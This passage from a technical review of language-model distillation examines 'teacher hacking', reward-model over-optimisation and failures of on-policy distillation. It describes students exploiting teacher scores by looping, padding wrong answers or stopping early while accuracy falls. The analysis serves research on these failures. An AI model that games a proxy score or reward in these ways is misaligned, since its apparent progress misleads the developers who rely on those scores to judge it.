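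The two could combine because the metrics are measured on different text. The proxy metric uses new text from the teacher, which closely resembles the training set, while the golden metric uses text from the oracle, which resembles it less. A student that has started to memorise its training responses might still improve a little on similar text while getting worse on less similar text. If so, teacher hacking would be an early stage of overfitting that the proxy metric is poorly suited to detecting. Tiapkin and colleagues did not test this. One could do so by keeping the amount of data fixed, varying how flawed the teacher is, and checking whether the golden metric rises more with worse teachers.

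The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) distinguishes overfitting, which is training on data too narrow for the tests that follow, from over-optimisation, which is relying too much on an outside signal, such as a learned reward. By these definitions, the offline T5 students look at least partly overfitted, because more varied data helped them.

The distinction still matters in practice. Developers usually guard against overfitting by watching the loss on held-out examples and stopping training when it gets worse. In distillation, that loss is normally the distance from the teacher. In the main XSum run, it kept improving after the golden metric had started to get worse, so a developer following this rule would have stopped too late.

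### Can a flawed teacher be enough?

The age example at the start of this section involved no repeated data. The student's probability passed the true value before matching the teacher's exactly, and this can happen just as easily with fresh responses. Why, then, did the golden metric not rise in the online T5 runs?

The runs with fresh responses may have ended too early to show the rise. On XSum, the proxy metric fell by 60 per cent, from about 17.7 early in training to about 7.1 after 50 epochs, and it was still falling. In the age example, a student whose distance from the teacher had dropped by 60 per cent would be at a probability of about 0.36, still approaching the truth at 0.5. The XSum students might also never have come closer to the oracle than their teacher was. Fresh responses prevented the rise for 50 epochs, but a longer run could end differently.

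Hara and Hino give a formula that helps here. They measure each error as half the average squared difference. If t₀ is the true output, t the teacher's and s the student's, then

$$\text{true error} - \text{imitation error} = \text{teacher's error} + \mathbb{E}\big[(t_0 - t)(t - s)\big]$$

The last term depends on how the teacher's mistakes line up with what the student has yet to copy. In the age example, when the student is at 0.5, the true error is 0 and the imitation error is ½ × 0.2² = 0.02. The teacher's error is also 0.02, and the last term is (0.5 − 0.7) × (0.7 − 0.5) = −0.04. At this point, the student has only the teacher's mistake left to copy. When the student reaches 0.7, the last term is zero and the student's true error is 0.02, the same as the teacher's.

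Hara and Hino ran simulations that used fresh data at every step. The student's true error stopped falling at a level set by the teacher's flaw, and making the student larger barely changed the gap between the true error and the imitation error. They recommend improving the teacher in such cases, since a larger student would only copy the same flaw more closely.

Urakami, Miyoshi and Okada studied a much older model in *Statistical Mechanics of On-line Learning*, with a teacher and a student that were both too simple to represent the true rule. The teacher kept learning from the truth, while the student learned only from the teacher and never saw the same example twice. When the student's learning rate was low, its error on the true rule temporarily dropped below the teacher's and then climbed back to the teacher's level. At a high learning rate, the student was never better than its teacher.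 The model only partly matches teacher hacking because its teacher kept changing during training.

*Beyond the Teacher* (2026) reports a similar pattern in language models. Its experiments used ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. Students with 2 billion (Qwen3.5) and roughly 4 billion (Gemma 4) parameters learned from teachers with 27 and 31 billion. The students wrote their own training text and learned with forward KL, much like the online T5 students. They surpassed their teachers, mostly by succeeding at tasks the teachers usually failed, and then lost some of that lead as distillation continued.

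This result doesn't exactly meet the definition of teacher hacking, because success at household tasks isn't the same as distance from a true distribution. But it does show that a student's performance can decline late in training even when it trains on fresh, student-written text. It also suggests that further imitation can do more harm to a student that has overtaken its teacher than to one that is still behind.

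### How far the results reach

Tiapkin and colleagues published their work at ICML 2025, a major machine-learning conference. Nobody appears to have repeated the oracle experiment with larger models, and the original is small by current standards. Its largest teacher had 800 million parameters, and responses were limited to 80 to 256 tokens, depending on the task. By comparison, the students that Li and colleagues trained on mathematics wrote answers of 16,000 tokens and more.

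The closest check on a larger model comes from *In Good GRACEs* (2025), a paper about choosing teachers. A Llama student with 1 billion parameters did badly after learning from two much larger models, and the paper examines whether over-optimising on the teachers' text was the cause. The student had trained for four epochs on 16 responses per prompt. Its test performance improved with more epochs and with more responses, so the paper rules out that explanation.

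That agrees with the T5 results, in which a few epochs did no harm and extra responses helped. But it is a weak test of teacher hacking, because Tiapkin and colleagues would expect none in a run of four epochs on varied responses. Neither experiment shows how many epochs are safe for a much larger student. If bigger models memorise their training text in fewer epochs, teacher hacking could start sooner than it did for T5.

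## How far does the comparison with reward models hold?

Tiapkin and colleagues based the idea of teacher hacking on an older problem, reward-model over-optimisation. Many chatbots are trained partly with a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of responses and then scores new ones. Training pushes the chatbot towards responses that score highly. But the score is only an estimate of what people want, and if training continues past a certain point, the score keeps rising while the responses get worse.

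This is an instance of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A teacher's probabilities, like a reward model's scores, are an estimate of something else, so the comparison is natural.

### The scaling laws for reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They used it to label which response in each pair was better, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the proxy and gold scores.

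They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. In both cases they measured how far the result had moved from the starting model:

$$d = \sqrt{\text{KL}(\text{optimised model} \,\|\, \text{starting model})}$$

For best-of-n, this KL depends only on n and equals log n − (n − 1)/n. The gold reward R followed a different curve for each method:

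$$\text{best-of-}n:\; R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad \text{reinforcement learning: } R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants a and b come from fitting the data. In the first formula, a sets how fast the gold reward rises at the start, and b sets how strongly over-optimisation pulls it down. The slope, a − 2bd, reaches zero at d = a/(2b), where the reward is a²/(4b). With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5 and its height is 1.25:

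| Responses drawn, n | KL | d | Gold reward (invented a and b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.82 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

The average proxy score rises all the way down the table, because a larger sample has a higher maximum.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then accurately predicted the results up to 60,000. They are less sure of the reinforcement-learning formula near the start, where its slope is infinite.

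Larger proxies had a smaller b, and proxies trained on more comparisons also did better. A penalty for moving away from the starting model worked like early stopping and didn't improve the gold reward at any given distance, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

They attribute the two constants to different forms of Goodhart's law. In the regressional form, the proxy score is true quality plus random noise, so selecting for high scores partly selects for noise. If quality and noise are normally distributed with variances of 3 and 1 (invented numbers), a response that scores 2 points above average is, on average, only 1.5 points better. This shrinks the improvement but can't make the gold reward fall. They attribute the fall mainly to the extremal form, in which optimisation produces responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer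 answers were always better in that data, the proxy will keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

### Later work on the laws

The reinforcement-learning formula also describes methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers. The formula fitted these results with half the typical error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

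Gao and colleagues found no equally clean rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL that the optimised model may use up, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

They tested how the best gold reward depends on M, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. As M grew from 600 to 300,000, the reward closely followed √log M, with an R² of 0.97 to 0.99 when the comparisons contained no noise. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well, so it is more certain that the reward grows slowly with M than that it follows √log M exactly.

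In practice, the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling the comparisons justifies adding at most about 0.7 to the budget.

### The correspondence

Tiapkin and colleagues gave their oracle and teacher the same roles as the gold and proxy reward models:

| | Reward-model over-optimisation | Teacher hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-in for the truth | Gold reward model | Oracle |
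| Imperfect copy of it | Proxy reward model | Teacher |
| How the copy learned | From the gold model's choices between responses | From the oracle's responses |
| Model in training | Language model | Student |
| Measure of progress | Distance from the starting model, which grows | Distance from the teacher, which shrinks |
| Sign of harm | Gold reward falls | Distance from the oracle rises |
| End of the process | None, unless a penalty sets one | The student matches the teacher |

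### Where the comparison breaks

The last row shows the biggest difference. Training a language model to maximize a reward has no built-in limit. Without a penalty, the expected reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response, however bad that response is. In both of Gao and colleagues' formulas, the gold reward eventually falls without a lower bound.

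A student that fully matches its teacher is exactly as wrong as the teacher. Developers can also test the teacher before distillation begins, which they can't do with the model that a reward will produce.

The teacher's own error also limits a student that only comes close. Any measure that obeys the triangle inequality gives

$$\text{dist}(\text{student}, \text{truth}) \le \text{dist}(\text{student}, \text{teacher}) + \text{dist}(\text{teacher}, \text{truth})$$

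The gap between two probabilities is such a measure. In the example about mentioning a person's age, the teacher's probability was 0.7 and the true one was 0.5. A student whose probability is within 0.05 of the teacher's can therefore be at most 0.25 from the true one.

KL doesn't obey this rule, so a student can be close to its teacher in KL and still be much further from the truth. Suppose two answers are equally good, but the teacher gives one of them a probability of only 0.01 and the student gives it 0.0001. The forward KL from teacher to student is 0.036, but the KL from the truth is 1.61 for the teacher and 3.91 for the student. A student that matches its teacher exactly is guaranteed to be no worse than the teacher, but a small KL between them doesn't guarantee this.

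A developer can also use distance from the teacher to measure how much imitation remains, whereas distance from the starting model measures how much the model has changed but not how much further it should go. Gao and colleagues could fit the gold reward curve well but found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, whereas in the T5 experiments the proxy metric followed a simple law.

Another difference is that new responses were enough to prevent teacher hacking for 50 epochs in the T5 experiments, whereas Gao and colleagues' language models generated new responses throughout reinforcement learning and still over-optimised. This fits the view that the T5 students were partly overfitting. Gao and colleagues describe overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law in which the proxy is the score on a finite set of examples.

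### Where it becomes exact

For on-policy distillation with reverse KL, the teacher really is a reward model. Take any point in a text that the student has written. Splitting the logarithm in the reverse KL gives

$$\text{KL}(S \,\|\, T) = \sum_a S(a)\log S(a) - \sum_a S(a)\log T(a) = -\Big(\underbrace{\sum_a S(a)\log T(a)}_{\text{average reward}} + \underbrace{H(S)}_{\text{entropy}}\Big)$$

Minimising the left side is therefore the same as maximising the bracket on the right. The reward for a token is the teacher's log-probability, and the student also gets an entropy bonus for keeping its choices spread out. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* uses this derivation to treat the teacher as an "implicit reward model". The derivation holds for fixed prefixes, meaning the student's text before each token. Training keeps these fixed during an update, and the student then writes new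 ones.

The Australian question shows what each term does. The teacher again gives "Sydney" 0.7 and "Canberra" 0.3.

| Student: Sydney / Canberra | Average reward | Entropy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 / 0.50 | −0.780 | 0.693 | −0.087 |
| 0.70 / 0.30 | −0.611 | 0.611 | 0 |
| 1 / 0 | −0.357 | 0 | −0.357 |

If only the reward counted, the best student would always answer "Sydney". With the entropy term included, the best student gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.7, the same as the teacher. Distillation has this fixed end point because the reward and the entropy have equal weight, and a developer who changes those weights moves it.

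Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, rewrite the same objective in the usual form for training with a reward model. They bring in a reference model R, often the student's own starting point:

$$-\text{KL}(S \,\|\, T) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim S}\Big[\log \frac{T(a)}{R(a)}\Big] - \text{KL}(S \,\|\, R)$$

The first term rewards the student for following the teacher's departures from the reference, and the second penalizes it for leaving the reference. With equal weights, R cancels out, so any model can serve as the reference. Multiplying the reward by λ moves the optimum, as *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* (2026) also derives. Values between 0 and 1 put the optimum between the reference and the teacher, and values above 1 give the ExOPD target described earlier. If the reference gives both cities 0.5, the optimal probability of "Sydney" is 0.70 at λ = 1,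 the same as the teacher's. It rises above the teacher's to 0.74 at 1.25 and 0.78 at 1.5, and it approaches 1 as λ grows.

Going beyond the teacher can help when the teacher has moved in the right direction. Yang and colleagues improved a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by reinforcement learning on mathematics and used the result to teach the original model. Average scores on four competition tests were:

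| Model | Score, per cent |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 15.4 |
| Teacher | 46.0 |
| Student, λ = 1 | 46.5 |
| Student, λ = 1.25 | 48.0 |

With λ at 1.5, training could become unstable and scores could drop. Yang and colleagues suggest that the student was hacking the implicit reward by favoring tokens for which T/R was far too high. *REOPD* (2026) similarly argues that scaling every reward equally can amplify extreme peaks.

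*D²-OPD* restores a limit by capping the target's KL from the teacher at every token. With a cap of 1, tokens with a combined teacher probability of 0.0001 can't receive a combined probability above 0.18 in the new target. In one pair of Qwen3 models, removing the cap lowered the student's average mathematics score from 47.2 to 43.3, though each figure comes from a single training run. Removing extrapolation altogether lowered it to 34.2, so both extrapolating past the teacher and limiting the extrapolation helped.

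### Which conclusions carry over

Tiapkin and colleagues found teacher hacking, but not when students trained on their own text (on-policy distillation), which is the case where the comparison with reward models is exact. The evidence that reward hacking can happen in on-policy distillation comes from other experiments, in which students drifted into long, repetitive answers that their teachers scored highly.

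The warning about unfamiliar text applies well to teachers. A reward model is least reliable on responses unlike its training data, and a student's half-finished answer may be unlike anything its teacher would write. In *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*, Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026) had a 32-billion-parameter teacher finish a 1.5-billion-parameter student's partial answers to competition mathematics problems. As the student's part got longer, the teacher reached the right answer less often and was less confident about the next token. It stayed more confident when continuing its own text than when continuing the student's.

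This failure differs somewhat from the one Gao and colleagues describe. An over-optimised reward model gives bad responses high scores, while an uncertain teacher gives many tokens similar scores and so offers little guidance. Either way, a developer should check the teacher's scores on text the student wrote, because a teacher that answers well may still score poorly.

The lesson about penalties also applies to distillation. Penalizing the student for moving away from its starting model amounts to choosing a λ below 1, which stops the student partway. In the age example, where the student started at 0.2, a λ of about 0.62 would have put the optimum at the true value of 0.5. But if the true value had been 0.9, the same penalty would have made the student worse, and a developer without an oracle can't tell which case applies.

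The numerical laws for reward models don't carry over to distillation. They give gold reward as a function of how far a model has moved from its starting point, and the reward keeps falling as that distance grows. A student that stops changing once it matches its teacher can't follow such a curve. Aouad and colleagues' rule depends on the number of comparisons, and an ordinary teacher doesn't learn from comparisons.

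Retraining the proxy is another remedy for reward models. If developers collect new human judgements and retrain the reward model in k rounds, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts an extra gold reward of b·d·log k, assuming that a and b stay the same and that distances add up across rounds. The equivalent in distillation would be to retrain the teacher on correct answers to the prompts where the student is now going wrong. Fresh student responses alone aren't enough, because the same teacher scores them with the same errors. Tiapkin and colleagues kept each teacher fixed, so their results don't show how much retraining would help.

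## Can a student exploit its teacher when it trains on its own outputs?

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores it. The student can get better scores in two ways. It can change its next token to match what the teacher would write at that point, as intended, or it can drift towards text where the two models already agree, even if that text is poor. The student can exploit the teacher this way without any intent, because training strengthens whatever scores relatively well.

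The second route exists because the teacher scores each token given the text before it. If that text already contains the same sentence ten times, an eleventh copy is highly predictable and so scores well, even though the teacher would rarely have generated the first ten.

Suppose a student writes a wrong answer of 200 tokens with an average mismatch of 0.5 per token, for a total of 100. It then repeats its last sentence for another 1,800 tokens, with a mismatch of only 0.005 per token. The total rises to 109, but the average falls to about 0.055, so a developer who watched the average would see a ninefold improvement.

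### Loops that the teacher continues

*Mismatch Matters* reports loops of this kind in a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, meaning one trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. This student learned mathematics from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher. On a fixed set of problems, the share of responses containing repetitive loops rose from 16.8 per cent before training to 48.4 per cent after it. One response repeated "I hope it is correct" 149 times.

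The experimenters then built texts that repeated phrases from real loops more and more times. Sixteen repetitions cut the KL between student and teacher by a factor of 63. The teacher's next-token distribution also became more concentrated, so its scores gave the student almost no training signal to leave the loop.

In another test, the teacher took over the student's responses 200 tokens after a loop had begun and wrote the next 256 tokens. It continued the loop in 93 per cent of cases. The teacher used greedy decoding, which tends to favour repetition, so it might have stopped looping more often if it had sampled its tokens.

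When the mismatch is near zero, the teacher neither corrects a loop nor rewards it. *Mismatch Matters* offers only a conjecture about why loops become more common. One plausible reason is that most of the teacher's scores are negative, so training mainly lowers token probabilities, with the smallest reductions for tokens whose scores are near zero.

### A successful pair and a collapsed one

*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* compares a successful run with a failed one. In the successful run, the teacher was JustRL-1.5B, a version of the student that had received further reinforcement learning. In the failed run, the teacher was Qwen3-4B and the student was the same Qwen3 base model as in *Mismatch Matters*. The table shows results on three years of AIME problems.

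| Model | Accuracy | Average length, tokens | Hit the length limit | Severe repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL-1.5B (teacher) | 39.3% | 9,300 | 13.8% | 0% |
| Its student, before | 20.9% | 11,190 | 12.5% | 0% |
| Its student, after | 37.1% | 9,720 | 16.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B (teacher) | 19.6% | 3,090 | 2.1% | 0% |
| Its student, before | 0.2% | 1,180 | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Its student, after | 5.4% | 8,160 | 99.4% | 38.0% |

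The second student's accuracy was low to begin with and rose slightly. But almost every response now ran until it was cut off, a habit the student can't have copied from its teacher, which did this only 2.1 per cent of the time. The training loss converged as smoothly in this run as in the successful one, so monitoring it would not have revealed the problem.

The problem was visible in the teacher's scores before training began. The experimenters ranked the untrained student's responses by the average score the teacher gave them and split them into ten equal groups. With JustRL as the teacher, responses in the higher-scoring groups were shorter and more often correct. With Qwen3-4B, they were longer, more repetitive and more often cut off. Accuracy was close to zero in every Qwen3-4B group, so this teacher had almost no correct answers to score highly.

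Training then followed those scores. The experimenters measured how much less likely the student became to write its original responses, and compared the tenth that the teacher had scored lowest with the tenth it had scored highest. The difference grew to 0.07 in the successful run and to about 26 in the collapsed one, so by this measure the collapsed student had learned its teacher's preferences thoroughly.

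Successful training also seems to have worked mainly by making some of the student's existing responses more common. The experimenters checked hundreds of attempts at each of 90 problems and found no problem that only the trained student could solve. The comparison was tilted towards this result, because the untrained student got up to 1,024 attempts at disputed problems and the trained one only 256. Still, the result suggests that the responses a student tends to write before training matter a great deal, since the teacher can only score what the student writes.

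### Masking and warm-up

Two remedies changed which responses the student learned from without changing the teacher. The first, masking, computes the loss only on responses that end before the length limit. With the 4-billion-parameter teacher, masking raised average accuracy on four competition tests from 10.16 to 13.24 per cent, a gain of 3.08 points, even though only about a tenth of the responses remained in the loss. The gain was 2.58 points with a 30-billion-parameter teacher but only 0.51 points with an 8-billion-parameter teacher, and in the latter case accuracy fell on two of the four tests.

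The second remedy was a warm-up, in which the student first trains offline on its teacher's answers. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) had introduced it for this pair in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, using 200,000 teacher answers. In *Gains and Collapse*, the warmed-up student never produced the long, repetitive responses and reached 16.38 per cent. It also started the on-policy stage at a higher level of skill, so that stage can't account for the whole difference.

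Warm-up doesn't always help. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails*, tried it with two other student-teacher pairs. Final accuracy was 40.2 per cent with warm-up and 42.7 per cent without it in one pair, and 22.6 per cent with it and 22.7 per cent without it in the other. Their students were not base models, so they may have had less to gain from it. Training also failed in a different way, as the loss stopped falling early, while the student was still far from its teacher.

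### A student that can't stop

A simpler fault, mismatched end tokens, may explain much of the lengthening. A model ends its response by writing a special token, and *When EOS Tokens Disagree* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that the student and teacher in the collapsed Qwen3 pair use different ones. The student, a base model, writes a token that marks the end of a text, while the teacher, trained for conversation, mostly writes one that marks the end of a message.

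Suppose the student has finished its answer and gives its own end token a probability of 0.8. The teacher gives that token 0.001 and a different end token 0.9. The student's reward for stopping is then log(0.001/0.8), or −6.7. If the two tokens counted as a single action, the reward would be log(0.901/0.8), or +0.12. The reward therefore pushes the student to keep writing, even though the teacher also gives a high probability to stopping.

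During training, the student's probability for its own end token at the end of its responses fell from about 0.8 to nearly zero. It didn't learn the teacher's end token instead, because it gave that token a probability of about one in 100 billion, and, as the planted errors showed, a student trained with reverse KL hardly learns a token that it almost never writes.

Yang, Yu and colleagues first set the software to accept either token as the end of a response, which changed almost nothing. They then changed the scoring to treat the tokens as equivalent, and response lengths stayed much closer to the teacher's. The scoring change also worked for Llama and Gemma models.

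This weakens the case that the student in *Gains and Collapse* was mainly exploiting its teacher's high scores for repetition. A student that no longer produces its end token keeps generating text until it is cut off, and the teacher penalises repetition very little. The warm-up may have worked partly because training on the teacher's answers also teaches the student to use the teacher's end token.

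Mismatched end tokens are not the only cause of longer responses. In K2-Horizon, a model with 7 billion parameters, the student learned the teacher's end token, but its responses grew longer again late in training. Yang, Yu and colleagues could not explain this second increase by the mismatch.

### Learning where the models disagree

The remedy in *Mismatch Matters*, called TIDE, ignores positions where student and teacher roughly agree and concentrates on two kinds of disagreement.

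One is a token that the student writes and the teacher considers very unlikely. The ordinary penalty for such a token has no upper limit, and the most negative 1 per cent of tokens accounted for nearly half of the total gradient. If a is the ordinary score, the teacher's log-probability minus the student's, TIDE replaces it with

$$h(a) = 2\,(e^{a/2} - 1)$$

| Ordinary score, a | TIDE's score, h(a) |
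|---|---|
| −0.1 | −0.098 |
| −1 | −0.79 |
| −5 | −1.84 |
| −20 | −2.00 |

Small penalties hardly change, and large ones level off at −2.

The other kind is a token that the teacher favours and the student almost never writes. In 95.5 per cent of the positions where the teacher's first choice was outside the student's top 16, the student had less than a 1 per cent chance of writing that choice in four tries. TIDE therefore trains the student on the teacher's 16 most probable tokens, even if the student has not written them. Each correction applies to the worst 20 per cent of positions.

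These are the results for the Qwen3 base student, averaged over nine mathematics tests:

| Training | Accuracy | Average length, tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9% | 13,500 |
| Standard on-policy distillation | 6.9% | 22,400 |
| Only the 20% of positions with the largest penalties | 14.6% | 29,700 |
| The same, with limited penalties | 18.6% | 23,600 |
| Only the teacher's missing tokens | 18.3% | 13,900 |
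| TIDE (both corrections) | 20.3% | 7,300 |

TIDE also cut the share of responses without a properly marked final answer from 65.5 per cent under standard distillation to 5.4 per cent. Much of this problem existed before distillation, since about 57 per cent of the untrained student's responses also lacked a properly marked answer.

Length and accuracy were partly separate problems, since training only on the largest penalties more than doubled accuracy but made the responses even longer. The part of TIDE that teaches the teacher's missing tokens shortened responses the most, and a missing end token would be among these. So TIDE may be repairing the end-token mismatch, though it wasn't designed to.

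When student and teacher started out more alike, TIDE scored only one point higher than standard distillation, 46.7 per cent against 45.7. *Mismatch Matters* tested just two student-teacher pairs, both on mathematics. TIDE also assumes that the teacher is reliable at each position. Its second correction works much like forward KL, which readily passed rare planted errors to students, so it could pass on such errors too.

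### Higher scores, lower accuracy

The collapsed Qwen3 student ended slightly more accurate than it began. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports something closer to hacking, where the average score rose while accuracy fell.

Students exploited the teacher in two opposite ways. Some padded wrong answers with filler, which diluted the penalties as in the example at the start of this section. Others learned to write a safe opening, such as a restatement of the problem, and then stop. Suppose the opening's 20 tokens score +0.1 each, and the 480 tokens needed to solve the problem would score −0.3 each. Stopping after the opening gives an average of +0.1 per token, while finishing gives about −0.28.

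Averaging can't be the whole explanation. The usual update credits each token only for its own score, so a better average doesn't directly reward the decision to start padding or to stop early. Dilution does explain why training barely corrects a long wrong answer. Wang and colleagues report that limiting or compressing extreme scores removed both behaviours.

They also found that the strongest of four teachers produced the worst student. This teacher, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved by reinforcement learning, left its student scoring about 2 per cent on AIME 2025. The best student came from a weaker 1.7-billion-parameter model trained in the same way. With the strongest teacher, the student's correct responses had lower average scores than its wrong ones throughout training.

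### How reliable are the teacher's scores?

*Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) checked teachers' scores against known answers. For each of 500 mathematics questions, Ding and Zhang took one correct and one incorrect response from the student and looked only at the tokens of the final answer. They counted a score as noisy if it was negative for a correct answer or positive for an incorrect one.

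| Teacher | Correct answers penalised | Wrong answers rewarded | Noise rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 20.4% | 40.8% | 30.6% |
| 30 billion | – | – | 34.7% |
| 235 billion | 97.8% | 3.4% | 50.6% |

The largest teacher had a noise rate of about 50 per cent because it penalised nearly everything the student wrote, not because it scored wrong answers as right.

A negative score doesn't necessarily mislead the student either, because the expected update depends on how a token's score compares with the average. Suppose the student gives the right answer a probability of 0.6, a wrong answer 0.39 and another wording of the right answer 0.01. The teacher gives them 0.3, 0.05 and 0.65. Their scores are −0.69, −2.05 and +4.17, and the average weighted by the student's probabilities is −1.18. The right answer's negative score would count as noise, but it is above the average, so the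 expected update makes that answer more likely.

The scores are probably also least informative at the final answer, since it usually follows from the reasoning before it, as in the ice-cube puzzle. Scores averaged over whole responses look better. Li, Zuo and colleagues found that a correct response had a higher average score than an incorrect one 73 per cent of the time for a teacher that improved its student, and 75 per cent of the time for one that failed to improve the same student. So poor scores can't explain every failure. The researchers suggest that the second teacher's corrections at different tokens may have cancelled out, but they did not test this.

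### Scores late in a long response

Li, Zuo and colleagues measured how much a teacher can still help as the student's text gets longer. They collected student responses of more than 16,000 tokens, cut them at various points and had the teacher finish them. The teacher was 37 percentage points more accurate than the student would have been when it took over after 1,000 tokens, but only 2 points more accurate after 16,000. Some of this decline is unavoidable, because a nearly finished response leaves little to improve.

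In training runs, longer responses also helped only up to a point. Li, Zuo and colleagues tried six maximum response lengths with one pair of models. Limits of 3,000 and 7,000 tokens worked best, while runs with limits of 10,000 and 15,000 became unstable late in training. In the 15,000-token run, the student's uncertainty rose first at the end of its responses and then at earlier tokens. Liu, Lou and colleagues found that results improved up to 9,000 tokens, levelled off around 16,000 and dropped at 39,000.

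Their remedy adds a reward for tokens that make the teacher more confident about the token that follows. It raised a 7-billion-parameter student's average score by 2.57 points over ordinary on-policy distillation. The results in *Mismatch Matters* are a reason for caution, because a repetitive loop also makes the teacher more confident. High confidence can therefore come from familiar text or from repetition.

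### Training on wrong answers

The students in *Correcting or Continuing?* got worse when they trained on problems they often failed, although they had the capacity to do better. When Yang, Zhang and colleagues showed the untrained student a worked solution, its accuracy on 116 problems that it did not reliably solve rose by 26.9 points.

The headline statistic overstates the evidence that training caused the harm. Accuracy fell in all eight configurations, which would happen by chance with probability 0.0078, but one configuration used no teacher and another imitated reference solutions directly. For the five configurations in the main comparison, the probability is 0.063. Three repeats of one of these five changed accuracy by −6.7, −20.0 and 0 points.

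### Students that improve anyway

Ding and Zhang trained one student only on responses with noisy final-answer scores, another only on the remaining responses, and a third on both. All three reached similar accuracy after a similar number of steps, which suggests that the noisy scores did not do serious damage.

This shows that the noise rates of 30 to 50 per cent are a poor guide to how much a student will learn. Wrong scores could still be harmful in general. The final answer is only a few tokens in a response of hundreds or thousands, so even a "noisy" response may have received mostly useful scores.

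Ding and Zhang then removed the teacher. They gave a fixed score of −0.5 to the 20 per cent of written tokens that the student had considered least probable, and the student improved about as much as with standard distillation. With a fixed score of +0.2 instead, the student got worse, and its responses shrank to almost nothing within 40 steps. When Ding and Zhang made the penalty stronger where the student was less certain, accuracy on AIME'24 reached 50.0 per cent, compared with 35.1 per cent for distillation from a 4-billion-parameter teacher.

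Some of the improvement credited to distillation may come from making the student less likely to write tokens to which it assigns low probability. A developer can check this by running the same training with a fixed penalty instead of a teacher. This effect can't explain everything students learn, because students in other experiments acquired the teacher's planted errors and newly learned facts, and a fixed penalty contains no information about either.

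The same process might also help loops persist. Every token in an established loop is highly probable, so a method that mostly suppresses improbable tokens would leave the loop intact.

### Why fresh text was enough in 2025

Tiapkin and colleagues found no teacher hacking when students trained on fresh text, including text they had written themselves. The later Qwen3 students also wrote fresh text throughout training and still collapsed. The experiments differ in at least five ways:

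| | T5 experiments, 2025 | Collapsed Qwen3 runs, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | T5, up to 800 million parameters | Student of 1.7 billion, teachers of 4 and 8 billion |
| Starting point | Both models trained on the oracle's responses | Base student, teacher trained as an assistant |
| Response length | At most 80 to 256 tokens | Thousands of tokens |
| Loss | Forward KL and others, over all next tokens | Reverse KL, from the token written |
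| Measure of truth | Distance from the oracle | Correct answers, length and repetition |

The student's starting point is the factor with the most direct evidence. With the same teacher, warming up the student prevented the collapse, and so did treating the two end tokens as one. Training the T5 student on the oracle's responses was in effect a warm-up too.

There is also some direct evidence that response length matters, from the runs that became unstable only with higher length limits. A response of 256 tokens has room for only a short loop. But the shortest limit that Li, Zuo and colleagues tried was about 500 tokens, and their models were all very different from T5, so the comparison is indirect.

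The choice of loss seems to matter less. Tiapkin and colleagues got the same result with forward and reverse KL. Li, Zuo and colleagues got similar accuracy whether they scored only the token the student wrote or compared the models on the student's 4, 16 or 64 most probable tokens. Zhao and colleagues found little difference between using 16 tokens and using the whole vocabulary. The last two comparisons did not use the pair that collapsed, though.

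Nobody has tested how the results depend on the model type or the measure of truth, and the measure could matter a lot. With forward KL, the T5 experiments computed the golden metric only on the oracle's text, so a student that looped only in its own text could still score well. Measuring on the student's text might not help, because the oracle could assign a loop as high a probability as the teacher does.

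Fresh text also does not protect a student from a teacher with worse habits. Li, Zuo and colleagues used JustRL-1.5B as a student and gave it a 7-billion-parameter teacher that scored slightly higher on mathematics tests. The student lost nearly all its gains from reinforcement learning and ended at about the level of its earlier version. Using that earlier version as the teacher gave almost the same result. The explanation, which does not involve loops, is that the student learned the way of reasoning that reinforcement learning had replaced.

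A direct test would repeat the oracle experiment with responses of several thousand tokens and a student that starts far from its teacher. It would need to measure the correctness and repetition of the student's finished responses as well as their distance from the oracle.

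## What can correct a teacher's errors during distillation?

Removing a teacher's systematic errors takes information from outside the teacher, such as true labels, a checker, a reward or a second source like the student's existing knowledge. More samples from the teacher can average out random slips, but not systematic errors. For example, a teacher might give a probability of 0.7 to Sydney being Australia's capital. A method that trains only on this teacher's output would produce the same student whether the capital were Sydney or Canberra, so the student can't be right in both cases.

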